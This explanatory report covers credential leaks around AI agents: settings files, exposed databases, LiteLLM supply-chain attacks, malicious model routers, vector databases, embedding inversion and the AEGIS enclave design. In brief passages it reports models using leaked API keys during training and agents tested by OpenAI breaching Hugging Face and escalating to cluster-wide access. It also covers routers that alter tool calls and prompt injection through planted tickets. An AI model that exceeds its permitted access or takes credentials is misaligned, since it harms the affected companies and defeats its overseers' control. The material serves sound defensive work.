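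The headline relies on the assistant's own admission, which is weak evidence because a model can give a wrong account of what it did. TechRadar also tags the article with a product from NordLayer, a security vendor. One case can't show how common such leaks are, but this one happened in an ordinary way. An agent that needs one setting often reads the whole file, which puts every password in it into the model's context. Warning the agent doesn't reliably help, since a warning in one session affects the next only if the program saves it and the model follows it. Keeping production passwords out of the runtime would have prevented their leak whether or not the assistant cooperated.

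A runtime can also copy secrets into new files. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, it saves the approved command in a settings file in the project folder, often word for word, including any password. A developer who publishes the project may publish this file too.

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the application security vendor Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in repository histories, shared settings and saved chat transcripts. InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) reports more than 104,000 settings files, so at most about 1% of them contained a secret.

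InternetUA also cites GitGuardian's far higher count of 31,088 distinct secrets, 5,343 of which still worked when GitGuardian found them. The two companies' totals differ too much to give a reliable overall number, but even the lower one amounts to thousands of leaked secrets. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to keep the file out of version control. Boris Cherny, who leads the tool's development, said the team was considering a built-in secret scanner and changes to how permissions work.

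Published keys are available to agents as well as people. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had used leaked API keys during training (Kovacs, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, 2026).

### Moltbook: 1.5 million tokens in one database

A platform that hosts other people's agents can lose all of their credentials at once. Moltbook, the social network whose database Wiz found open, gave every agent an API key for posting and stored the keys in a database hosted on Supabase.

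Wiz's researchers found the flaw within minutes by browsing Moltbook like ordinary users, according to their report, which TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster* quotes. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a Supabase key. According to Neowin, exposing this key is normally safe if the database has row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows each caller may read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole production database.

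Wiz counted 1.5 million agent tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and roughly 4.75 million records in total. Moltbook secured the database within hours, with Wiz's help. The token count overstates the number of independent agents, because many accounts were bots that people ran in bulk. Gal Nagli of Wiz described the network as largely "humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

An outsider with a stolen token could post as someone else's agent. *Agents run amok*, published by the identity management vendor Okta, gives the example of a popular agent that starts promoting a cryptocurrency fraud. Write access to the database was arguably worse, because an intruder could have changed existing posts that many agents would later read, planting a prompt injection without taking over any account.

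Moltbook could cancel at once all the tokens it had issued, but only OpenAI or the keys' owners could cancel the OpenAI keys that Wiz found in private messages.

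## What can go wrong between an agent and its model?

Each support desk agent sends text to a model provider many times during a task, and that text can include customers' details and any secret in the model's context. TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting internet traffic, protects the text in transit. But TLS only covers one connection, and if the company uses a model gateway, the agent's connection ends there.

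Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe the path of a request through such a server:

1. The agent opens a TLS connection to the gateway and sends its request along with a key that the gateway issued.
2. The gateway decrypts the request, checks the key and chooses one of its accounts with a provider.
3. It adds that account's provider key, opens a second TLS connection and forwards the request.
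4. The provider replies over the second connection. The gateway decrypts the reply, records how many tokens the request used and sends the reply on to the agent over the first connection.

The whole exchange is in plain text inside the gateway, between the two connections. This includes the prompts, the tool results, any credentials they contain and the tool calls in the model's replies. The agent can't tell whether the reply it receives is the one the provider sent.

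With a gateway, the support desk's four agents no longer need the provider's key. Each needs a gateway key instead, so there are still ten agent-secret pairs, but a gateway key works only at the gateway, and the company can limit it to certain models or a certain amount of use. But an intruder who takes over the gateway gets the keys of every provider it uses and can read or change everything the agents and models send each other.

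Gateways can also leak secrets without an intruder. In March 2026, LiteLLM, the company that maintains the widely used open-source gateway of the same name, reported that the gateway could write callers' API keys to its logs in plain text. This happened when a guardrail (a custom check on requests) returned the full request as its result, which the gateway then logged. Administrators could find the keys in spending records, and so could anyone with access to the monitoring system. Model calls still worked normally, so users had little reason to notice.

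### How a security scanner led attackers to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is also a Python library that other programs use to call models, so many projects install it without their developers choosing it directly. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index of Python packages where projects usually get it. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* and Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) trace the attack to Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Both companies sell security products, but their accounts agree on the main steps.

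1. In late February, an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole an access token. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed this on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and later said the attackers might have seen some of the new ones.
2. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to point Trivy's release labels at malicious code. Build systems that fetched the scanner by its label then ran this code, which copied secrets from the build machine. The normal scan ran afterwards, so the output looked right.
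3. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
4. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, they published version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran when a program loaded the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Its code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM.
5. The code encrypted the secrets it found and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

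According to Trend Micro, the code looked for more than 50 categories of secret, including SSH keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the API keys of every model provider configured on the machine. If it found credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in the environment variables, it used them to read the company's secrets store there. A company could therefore lose even passwords it had moved out of files and into that store, because the machine had permission to fetch them. On Kubernetes, the code also tried to install a back door on every machine in the cluster.

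Datadog therefore advises affected organisations to replace every credential that the process could read or fetch, starting with those that can publish code. Uninstalling the package is not enough, since the attackers may already have the secrets and the back door stays in place.

The attack was discovered because a bug in the attackers' code made it start more and more copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed the problem while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. Trend Micro estimates that the theft could have continued for days or weeks without the bug.

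### Were half of all installs unpinned?

PyPI's *Incident Report* records more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. PyPI received the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package at 2 hours 32 minutes. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, give a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes, but PyPI's longer time is more believable. Reaching that many downloads in 40 minutes would have taken about 3,000 a minute, well above PyPI's normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM combined.

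PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, meaning that they fetched the latest version instead of a fixed one. PyPI's arithmetic is sound, since 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes is about 783 a minute, and PyPI puts the normal rate at 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The first rate is 46% of the second, or 39% to 53% across the weekly range.

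The result depends heavily on the normal download rate. Trend Micro reports 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 2,360 a minute, which would make the unpinned share only 33%. A weekly average also includes nights and weekends, but the attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours, when the usual rate may be higher. Some downloads probably came from mirrors and security scanners that copy new releases automatically. A third to a half is a reasonable estimate of the unpinned share of downloads, but not of organisations.

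Pinning protected some users. LiteLLM said in a March notice that its official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs to run, was not affected, because the image uses fixed versions of its dependencies.

### Locks, delays and short-lived tokens

PyPI recommends two protections for people who install packages. The first is a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. The installer rejects any file with a different fingerprint. A lock file protects a project only until someone updates it, so a developer who updated one during those two and a half hours could have locked in the malicious version.

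A dependency cooldown covers that case. The developer sets the installer to ignore any release younger than, say, three days, which gives other people time to find malware in it. This also delays security fixes, although two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt them by default. A cooldown works only if someone finds the malware during the wait, and in March that happened only because the malware had a bug.

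PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers to people who publish packages. An ordinary PyPI token is long-lived, so a thief can use it months later. With a Trusted Publisher, the build system proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that soon expires. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after March. Dholakia and Jaffer's *April Townhall Updates* describes further changes, such as running the stages of a build in separate environments so that one compromised stage can't reach every secret.

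The new defences did not prevent a second attack. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), who both work for LiteLLM, explain how in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. Their account is unusually frank about the company's mistakes.

On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The company soon removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The agents on that platform proposed code changes on GitHub, so the platform held a GitHub token. That token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full permissions.

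The attackers used the master key on 10 October to get into the platform and take the token, which gave them owner access to every repository. They ran their own workflows to collect more secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. They tried to change the release repository through the normal approval process and failed, so they used the owner's token to switch off its restrictions.

A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule to release fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attackers had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attackers remove the rule anyway.

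| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First stolen or exposed secret | A token from Trivy's repository | The master key of LiteLLM's agent platform |
| Why attackers still had access | Aqua Security didn't replace its credentials all at once | LiteLLM removed the file but didn't cancel the key |
| How they published the malware | With a stolen PyPI token | Through LiteLLM's own release system |
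| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Not affected | Affected |

The October download count comes from Wiz, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could use. People who do this run models at the victim's expense or sell the access. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October. Australian police have charged two men whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

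Short-lived publishing tokens did little good in October because the attackers controlled the system that receives them. Signatures didn't help either, since a valid signature proves where a release was built, not that its code is safe. Lock files and cooldowns don't depend on the publisher's security. A three-day cooldown would have kept both malicious releases off a machine, with more than two days to spare. These are the most useful lessons from the two attacks for the support desk, along with the narrower one that an agent that proposes code changes should not carry the organisation owner's token.

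### When the fix can't wait three days

Cooldowns become a problem when the gateway itself has a flaw, because they also delay the fix. On 15 October 2026, less than a week before the second attack, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) advised users to install a fix immediately. An administrator with a strict three-day delay would have had to make an exception to follow that advice.

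Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents have made this much faster, and has announced a private registry that supplies fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. Users without access to the registry run vulnerable software for longer than if LiteLLM released the fixes to everyone at once, although attackers may also take longer to learn of the flaws.

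Wiz researchers scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login, according to Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*. A stranger could use these gateways without exploiting any flaw. The researchers also found that someone with a valid login could run code with full control of the machine, through a feature that lets administrators write their own guardrails.

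LiteLLM can forward agents' requests to tool servers as well as to models, and two flaws in this part of the software attracted attackers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attempts to exploit both of them on the company's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what intruders do:

- CVE-2026-59822 is an authentication bypass. When LiteLLM failed to validate a caller's token, it should have refused the request, but it continued with an identity that had no restrictions. Any made-up token therefore gave access to the tool servers behind the gateway. Shriki confirmed the flaw on hundreds of servers.
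- CVE-2026-42271 is a command injection. LiteLLM let users test a tool server's settings before saving them, and it ran whatever command the settings contained. Attackers submitted a script that started a cryptocurrency miner as a separate process. The script then sent back a proper reply, so the test appeared to succeed. Combined with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework, the attack needed no account.

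Outside researchers have linked a ransomware group called Qilin to attacks that combine CVE-2026-42271 with the Starlette flaw, according to Wiz.

Some intruders on the honeypots knew LiteLLM well. They read the master key from the running program's memory when it wasn't in a file. They also queried the gateway for the models it could reach, which helps an attacker decide whether to steal the keys or use the gateway for free. On decoys running agent frameworks, Wiz saw signs of prompt injections that told an agent to run a command and contact the attacker's server, so the attacker could tell that the injection had worked without reading the agent's answer. Wiz inferred the wording of the prompts, which it didn't capture, from the commands that ran.

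Wiz sells tools for finding exposed AI services. It gives no totals for these attacks, and a honeypot is easier to break into than a well-run server, so the data show what attackers try but not how often they succeed against real companies. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) supports the main point with evidence from a real intrusion, in which attackers searched a LiteLLM gateway's environment variables for model providers' keys, the master key and database logins. Gund and Maniath work for Microsoft, which also sells security software.

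As with Langflow, some intruders only want to mine cryptocurrency. In June 2026, the security vendor Darktrace found a miner on a LiteLLM server that had access to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that the server accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet. Darktrace couldn't confirm that the attackers got in that way, and it found no link to any known LiteLLM flaw. The next day, a different account in the same company tried to list the available Bedrock models, but Darktrace had no evidence that the two events were connected.

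By November 2026, attackers were using AI agents to find these servers. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes a campaign that Amazon's threat intelligence team detected on its decoy network, MadPot. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that automates security testing, against LiteLLM and Dify servers on the internet. They wanted the API keys those servers use for model providers and other services. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) extends the warning to Open WebUI, a chat interface, and One API, another gateway program.

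The evidence comes from decoys, so it doesn't show how many real servers lost keys. The campaign does make it riskier to rely on being an obscure target, because an agent can test thousands of servers with little effort and adapt to each one. The support desk's gateway serves only the company's own agents, so it doesn't need to be reachable from the internet. Wiz also recommends giving the gateway's cloud role few permissions and blocking outgoing connections where possible. The gateway has to reach the model providers but rarely needs to connect to unknown servers.

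### 428 routers run by other people

A third-party router has the same access to plain text as a company's own gateway, but someone outside the company controls the machine. People use these routers because one account gives access to many models, often at a low price.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the team opened an account on each router, connected a coding agent in an isolated environment, and carried out every tool call that came back. They also planted canary credentials, which are working credentials whose only purpose is to alert their owner when somebody uses them.

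Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed.

These rates are weak evidence about established companies that sell the same service under contract, because the sample wasn't random and 400 of its 428 routers were free services from public communities. Only one of the 28 paid routers was malicious, which is too little data to show whether paying makes users safer.

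For the routers in the sample, the counts are more likely too low than too high. A router that copied the AWS credentials but never used them would have gone undetected. Two of the nine injecting routers also hid their behaviour. According to Crosley, one waited until it had handled 50 requests, so a shorter test would have missed it. The other acted only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go project and was in a mode that runs commands without asking the user.

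A router can also endanger its users without its operator intending to. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up weakly protected decoy routers, which handled 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already working without asking for approval. An operator who buys cheap capacity from someone else may therefore be passing customers' prompts and secrets through a server that neither the operator nor the customers know about.

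Agents that run commands without a person checking them first are the easiest victims, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). The paper also reports 1.25 million downloads of New API, a common template for building these routers.

Suppose the support desk's engineering agent used a malicious router. The model returns a tool call to install a well-known package, and the router changes the package name to that of a similarly named package the attacker controls. The altered call has the correct format, and the agent never receives the original. The router can also search the agent's requests for secrets, such as the repository key that the engineer pasted into the chat.

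### Why checks on the agent's side fall short

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without help from the router or the provider. Xie and colleagues, who build on their work, report that attackers can get around all three.

| Defence | What it does | How an attack can succeed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Blocks any tool call that the user's rules don't allow | A rule that permits a package site also permits a malicious package on that site |
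| Anomaly screening | Looks for unusual replies | The router can make its change look ordinary, or wait for a suitable moment |
| Transparency log | Keeps a permanent record of every reply | The log contains the altered reply, with no original to compare it with |

The gate and the log are still useful. A gate that allows only a few exact commands greatly limits what a router can make an agent run, and a log helps investigators afterwards. But all three defenses examine replies, and by the time a reply arrives, the router has already read the request and any secret in it. Keeping credentials out of prompts protects better against theft, though it doesn't stop a router from changing a tool call.

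Model providers could sign their replies so that an agent could detect tampering, but Liu and colleagues found no provider that did this. Signing also wouldn't stop the router from reading the traffic.

### AEGIS: a router whose operator can't read the traffic

Xie and colleagues propose a design called AEGIS that needs no change by the providers. It handles the plain text inside a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or modify. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact program in the enclave. A request then takes these steps:

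1. Before using the router, the user or the user's coding agent audits the enclave program's source code, builds it and records its fingerprint. The same source always produces the same fingerprint.
2. A small program next to the agent asks the enclave for an attestation. It checks the hardware's signature, compares the fingerprint with the recorded one, and confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside that enclave.
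3. Only after these checks pass does it send the prompt. Some earlier designs let the user verify the enclave only after sending the prompt, when a dishonest operator might already have read it.
4. The router's ordinary software, outside the enclave, checks the user's gateway key, chooses a provider account and handles billing. It gives the enclave the provider's key but never receives the prompt.
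5. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged. The audited program contains the list of permitted destinations, so the operator can't redirect the prompt elsewhere.

In tests, AEGIS withstood four attacks that succeeded against an ordinary router: altering tool calls, swapping software packages, acting only under certain conditions, and stealing secrets. It worked with three providers' interfaces and completed every request in tests with real providers. It added about 6 milliseconds per request, which is hardly noticeable when a model takes seconds to reply.

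The trusted part of the program has only 851 lines, so an audit is feasible. In a small trial, two coding agents searched for ten planted violations of the program's security rules. One found eight and the other found all ten. These results are encouraging for such short code, but a real attacker would choose a flaw that is harder to find than one planted for a test, and a single missed flaw could be enough for an attack to succeed.

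AEGIS works only if the hardware and its maker's signing keys are trustworthy, and the paper excludes attacks that extract secrets from an enclave through physical access or by measuring the processor's behaviour. The program that checks the attestation must also be genuine. A poisoned package on the user's machine, like the LiteLLM releases, could bypass it or read the prompts before encryption. The operator also has to adopt the design, and people who sell access in order to steal credentials won't. In practice, AEGIS lets honest operators prove that they can't read the traffic, and lets customers refuse operators who don't offer that proof.

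The operator still learns the length and timing of each message, which provider handled it and how many tokens it used, and can still block requests. AEGIS also assumes that the provider and the model are honest, so if a prompt injection leads the model to request a harmful action, the enclave delivers that request unchanged. The router software outside the enclave supplies the provider's keys, so an attacker who took over that software could steal the keys, but couldn't read the prompts.

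## How do vector databases and model hosts leak credentials?

The support desk's vector database holds years of past tickets so that its agents can look up how someone solved a similar problem. Customers sometimes put passwords in those tickets. Credentials can also leak from the programs that use the database and from the server it runs on.

| Where the credential is | How it gets out | What it opens |
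|---|---|---|
| In the indexed text | Anyone who can search the database can retrieve it | Whatever account the text describes |
| In a program that uses the database | A flaw or a published file reveals the database key | Every document the key covers, often with permission to change them |
| In the database server's own process | An intruder runs code on the server | Model providers, cloud storage and anything else the server can log in to |

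### A password in an old ticket

Suppose a customer can't export invoices to an outside accounting service and files a support ticket. The customer includes the password for that service so that an engineer can test the connection.

1. An indexing program splits the ticket into short passages.
2. It sends each passage to an embedding model, which returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. If an outside company runs the embedding model, that company receives the password too.
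3. The program stores the embedding next to the original passage and some details such as the ticket number. As Orca Security points out, these databases have to keep the original text to be useful, because an agent can't read an embedding.
4. Months later, another customer reports the same fault. The ticket reader searches for similar tickets, and the database returns the closest passages, including the one with the password.
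5. The program adds those passages to the model's context. The model may then repeat the password in its reply to the second customer, or the password may spread through logs and messages like any other secret in the context.

The ticket reader used a valid database key and made a reasonable search. But the database ranks passages by similarity, and it checks permissions only if a programmer configures it to.

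The company never issued this password, so it isn't among the desk's ten agent-secret pairs and the company can't cancel it. Old tickets can also expose the company's own secrets to agents that weren't given them. If an employee once pasted the payments key into a ticket, both the ticket reader and the engineering agent can find it, and the number of pairs rises from 10 to 12 without anyone changing a permission.

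The best time to remove a secret is before indexing, when there is only one copy to clean. Orca recommends stripping sensitive content from documents before they reach the database. This will miss some secrets, as did the scanners Tapwal and colleagues tested. A password a customer made up is harder to recognise than an API key with a standard prefix. So the desk also needs to control who can retrieve what.

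### Who may read each passage?

A retrieval-time access check relies on a list of permitted readers, which the indexing program stores with each passage. When an agent searches, the application (not the model) adds the identity of the person the agent is working for, and the database searches only the passages that person may read. Checking the agent's own permissions instead would make it a confused deputy again. The lists also need updating whenever someone loses access to the original document.

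At the support desk, a strict check would hide each customer's tickets from every other customer, so agents couldn't use one customer's past tickets to help another. The company could index a short description of each fault and its solution, without names or account details, and let agents search these descriptions when helping any customer. The check would still apply to the full tickets.

Developers can't assume that a vector database enforces access permissions correctly. Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, can divide its contents among tenants, such as different customers. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) reports that Chroma's only built-in role check tests whether a user has permission to read, but not which tenant that permission covers. A user with read access to one tenant can therefore read every tenant's data. Chroma's official documentation uses this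 check in all its examples.

A custom check doesn't fully solve the problem. According to HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026), Chroma's older API doesn't pass the tenant to the access check, and administrators can't turn that API off. Both flaws affected the latest version when HiddenLayer published them on 12 June 2026. Until there is a fix, it's safer to give each tenant a separate server, or to put a trusted program in front of Chroma that controls access and is the only program able to reach Chroma directly.

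### Databases that anyone could open

These checks don't help if strangers can query the database directly. Orca's researchers found several vector databases on the internet that required no login. The databases contained cloud access keys, API tokens and plain-text passwords, along with medical records and other personal data. One held a company's support tickets, in which customers had shared passwords for troubleshooting. The researchers used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms.

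Orca sells a product that finds exposed databases, and it doesn't say how many it examined or how many contained credentials. Its findings therefore show that the ticket scenario happens in practice, but not how common it is.

In April 2025, UpGuard (2025), which also sells security monitoring, found 1,170 Chroma databases on the internet, of which 406 (35%) returned data to an anonymous visitor. The rest returned an error or were empty. Most of the 406 seemed to be experiments with little unique data, so the share that leaks anything valuable is probably well below 35%. But one contained personal information about people who make content for the design company Canva, and another contained customer support chats. The survey is more than a year and a half old.

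Chroma doesn't require a login unless the administrator turns on authentication. This is convenient on a developer's laptop but dangerous when the same set-up moves to a public server. Elasticsearch, an older search database, also used to leave logins off by default, and according to UpGuard its developers changed the default because of frequent leaks.

An open database often lets visitors write as well as read. UpGuard demonstrated that an intruder could replace correct documents with ones that sent users to the intruder's site. If the support desk's database were open, an attacker could plant a prompt injection in an old ticket and wait for an agent to retrieve it.

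Turning on the login protects the database only while its key stays secret. AnythingLLM is an open-source program that lets people ask a model questions about their own documents. Before version 1.10.0, one of its setup pages returned the API key for Qdrant, another vector database, in plain text without requiring a login. The security vendor PointGuard AI describes this flaw, CVE-2026-24477, in *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* and found no confirmed attacks.

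Administrators should replace the key as well as update the software, as with Langflow's signing key. A private network would also have limited the damage, because a key is of little use to someone who can't connect to the database. Orca recommends allowing only the application servers that need a vector database to reach it. For the support desk, those are the indexing program and the two agents that search the database.

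### Can someone rebuild a secret from its embedding?

Embeddings can leak information about ordinary text, but the evidence is less clear for API keys. Some companies store only embeddings and keep the original documents elsewhere because they believe embeddings leak nothing.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text, an attack that tries to reconstruct text from its embedding. The attacker has stolen some embeddings and can use the embedding model that produced them. One language model guesses the text behind an embedding. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding, and a second language model uses the difference to improve the guess. Elaasar and Lopes repeated this cycle up to five times.

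The researchers trained the attack on about 8.8 million web passages, then tested it on 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts it recovered in full.

| Type of text | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed | GTR-base, an older open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions about health | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
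| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Health questions may have been recovered best because they often follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...". The attack's language models can complete a familiar pattern partly by guessing, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't run a version without the embedding to measure how much guessing contributed. The recovery rates also aren't an upper limit. The method's inventors recovered 92% of 32-token texts in their best setting, on different data, and more cycles or a wider search might have raised the rates here.

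These rates overstate the danger for keys. The study ignored capitalization when it counted matches, but a key with one letter in the wrong case usually doesn't work. Code also has familiar words and structure, which a random key lacks.

Passwords are a closer comparison. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) tested the vec2text attack on 1,000 passwords at each of three levels of difficulty. One trained version recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, while another recovered none at any level. The result therefore depends heavily on the embedding model and on how the attacker trained vec2text.

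An attacker who already knows most of a sentence can also test guesses directly. If the only unknown part is a four-digit code, the attacker can embed the sentence with each of the 10,000 possible codes and see which result is closest to the stolen embedding. A random 40-character key of letters and digits has 62^40 possible values, or about 5 × 10^71, which is too many to try. Keys could still be at risk if the embedding gets closer with each correct character, because that could guide the search. But the fall from 36% to 4% as passwords get harder suggests that current attacks would rarely recover a long random key exactly.

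Attacks are also getting easier to prepare. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train their attack on OpenAI's model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training or leaked examples, only the ability to query the embedding model. Every attack the paper reviews needs either that access or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This requirement does little to protect a company that uses a commercial embedding model, since an attacker can buy access to the same one.

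One proposed defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that this fails because the attacker can rescale each embedding to a standard length, which removes the secret number. Adding random noise obscures the text, but too much would make searches less accurate.

Inversion is a secondary concern for most companies because their databases store the passages in plain text beside the embeddings, so an intruder who steals the whole database can read the passages directly. A company that stores only the embeddings should protect them as carefully as the source documents.

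### When a database loads a stranger's model

A vector database server can hold secrets even if none of its documents contain them. Some vector databases run the embedding model themselves, so they have to download and load it. The model usually comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for anyone to download.

A model is mostly a large file of numbers, but its repository can also contain Python code that the loading program needs to build the model. If the program allows this code to run, loading a stranger's model runs the stranger's code with the program's own permissions.

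*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) describes a flaw in Chroma's Python server, CVE-2026-45829, that lets an attacker run code without logging in. Tonglet works for HiddenLayer, which sells scanners for AI models. A request to create a collection of documents can name an embedding model and turn on the setting that allows the model's code to run. The server downloads the model and runs its code before checking whether the caller has logged in, so the attacker's code has already run by the time the server returns an error. That code can read the server's environment variables, API keys, mounted secrets and stored data.

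Tonglet recommends moving the login check to the start and removing the caller's extra settings from the request. The second change matters because an early check doesn't stop someone with a valid login. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a related flaw where the login check comes first, but any user with permission to update a collection can make the server load a malicious model. At the support desk, an attacker who took over an agent with that permission could move to the database server.

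HiddenLayer found that 73% of the Chroma servers it could see on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, where the flaw exists. The share that is vulnerable is unclear but probably lower, because the 73% doesn't exclude servers running Chroma's Rust implementation, which isn't vulnerable and which the official Docker images have used since version 1.0.0.

OSV, a public vulnerability database, still listed no fix in its entry of 29 June 2026, several weeks after the vulnerability was published. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) covers version 1.0.0 and later. HiddenLayer says it contacted Chroma's developers four times between February and April and got no reply.

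Administrators can switch to the Rust server or allow only trusted programs to connect to the Python one. Blocking downloads from Hugging Face is a weaker protection. Lammerts (2026) notes in *CVE-2026-45829* that the request can also name a folder on the server, so an attacker who can place files there doesn't need the download.

### What a model host holds

A model host takes this risk every day because its business is to accept files from strangers. Hugging Face, for example, shows previews of uploaded datasets, so its machines have to open those files. It also runs users' applications on a service called Spaces and stores the API keys and tokens those applications need.

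Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (31 May 2024) reports unauthorised access to Spaces and a suspicion that the intruder had read some users' secrets. Hugging Face cancelled a number of its own tokens that were among those secrets and advised users to replace any key or token. As at Moltbook, it could not cancel keys for other companies' services.

Hugging Face also made narrower tokens the default, put the remaining Spaces secrets under a key management service, and abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made it easier to trace who had done what. These changes protected users' secrets better, but the attackers in the next serious intrusion used the company's own secrets.

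### July 2026: from one worker to 136 keys

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that AI agents OpenAI was testing carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began in a worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets. The worker needed to read untrusted files, but it also had access to live credentials.

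Hugging Face published an unusually detailed timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) uses that timeline to trace the credentials from system to system.

| Credential | Where the agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud keys and a fixed database password | The worker's environment variables | Cloud services and an internal database |
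| Temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role | The cloud metadata service | The Kubernetes cluster, under the machine's identity |
| Kubernetes tokens valid for 24 hours | The cluster, which issued them on request | More privileged programs' access, including stored secrets |
| VPN key | A stored secret that contained 136 keys | Internal networks and a route to the source code |
| Connector credential | The same stored secret | Administrator access to other clusters |
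| Signing key for login tokens | Among the stolen secrets | New, valid login tokens whenever the agents wanted them |

The 136 keys made the biggest difference because Hugging Face had stored them together, so whoever could read one could read them all. The agents used the VPN key among them to register devices on the company's private network 181 times. The connector credential was worse because several clusters shared it and it carried full administrator rights. The agents used it to get administrator access to two clusters within a second.

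OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents went from access to one worker to administrative and machine-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for several cloud environments and the company's messaging platform.

In the same report, however, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a worker's machine that let it read only that machine and the programs on it. Kubernetes blocked its attempts to list other resources or read stored secrets. The agents that got further used tokens with wider permissions, so the limits on each credential directly affected how far an agent could go.

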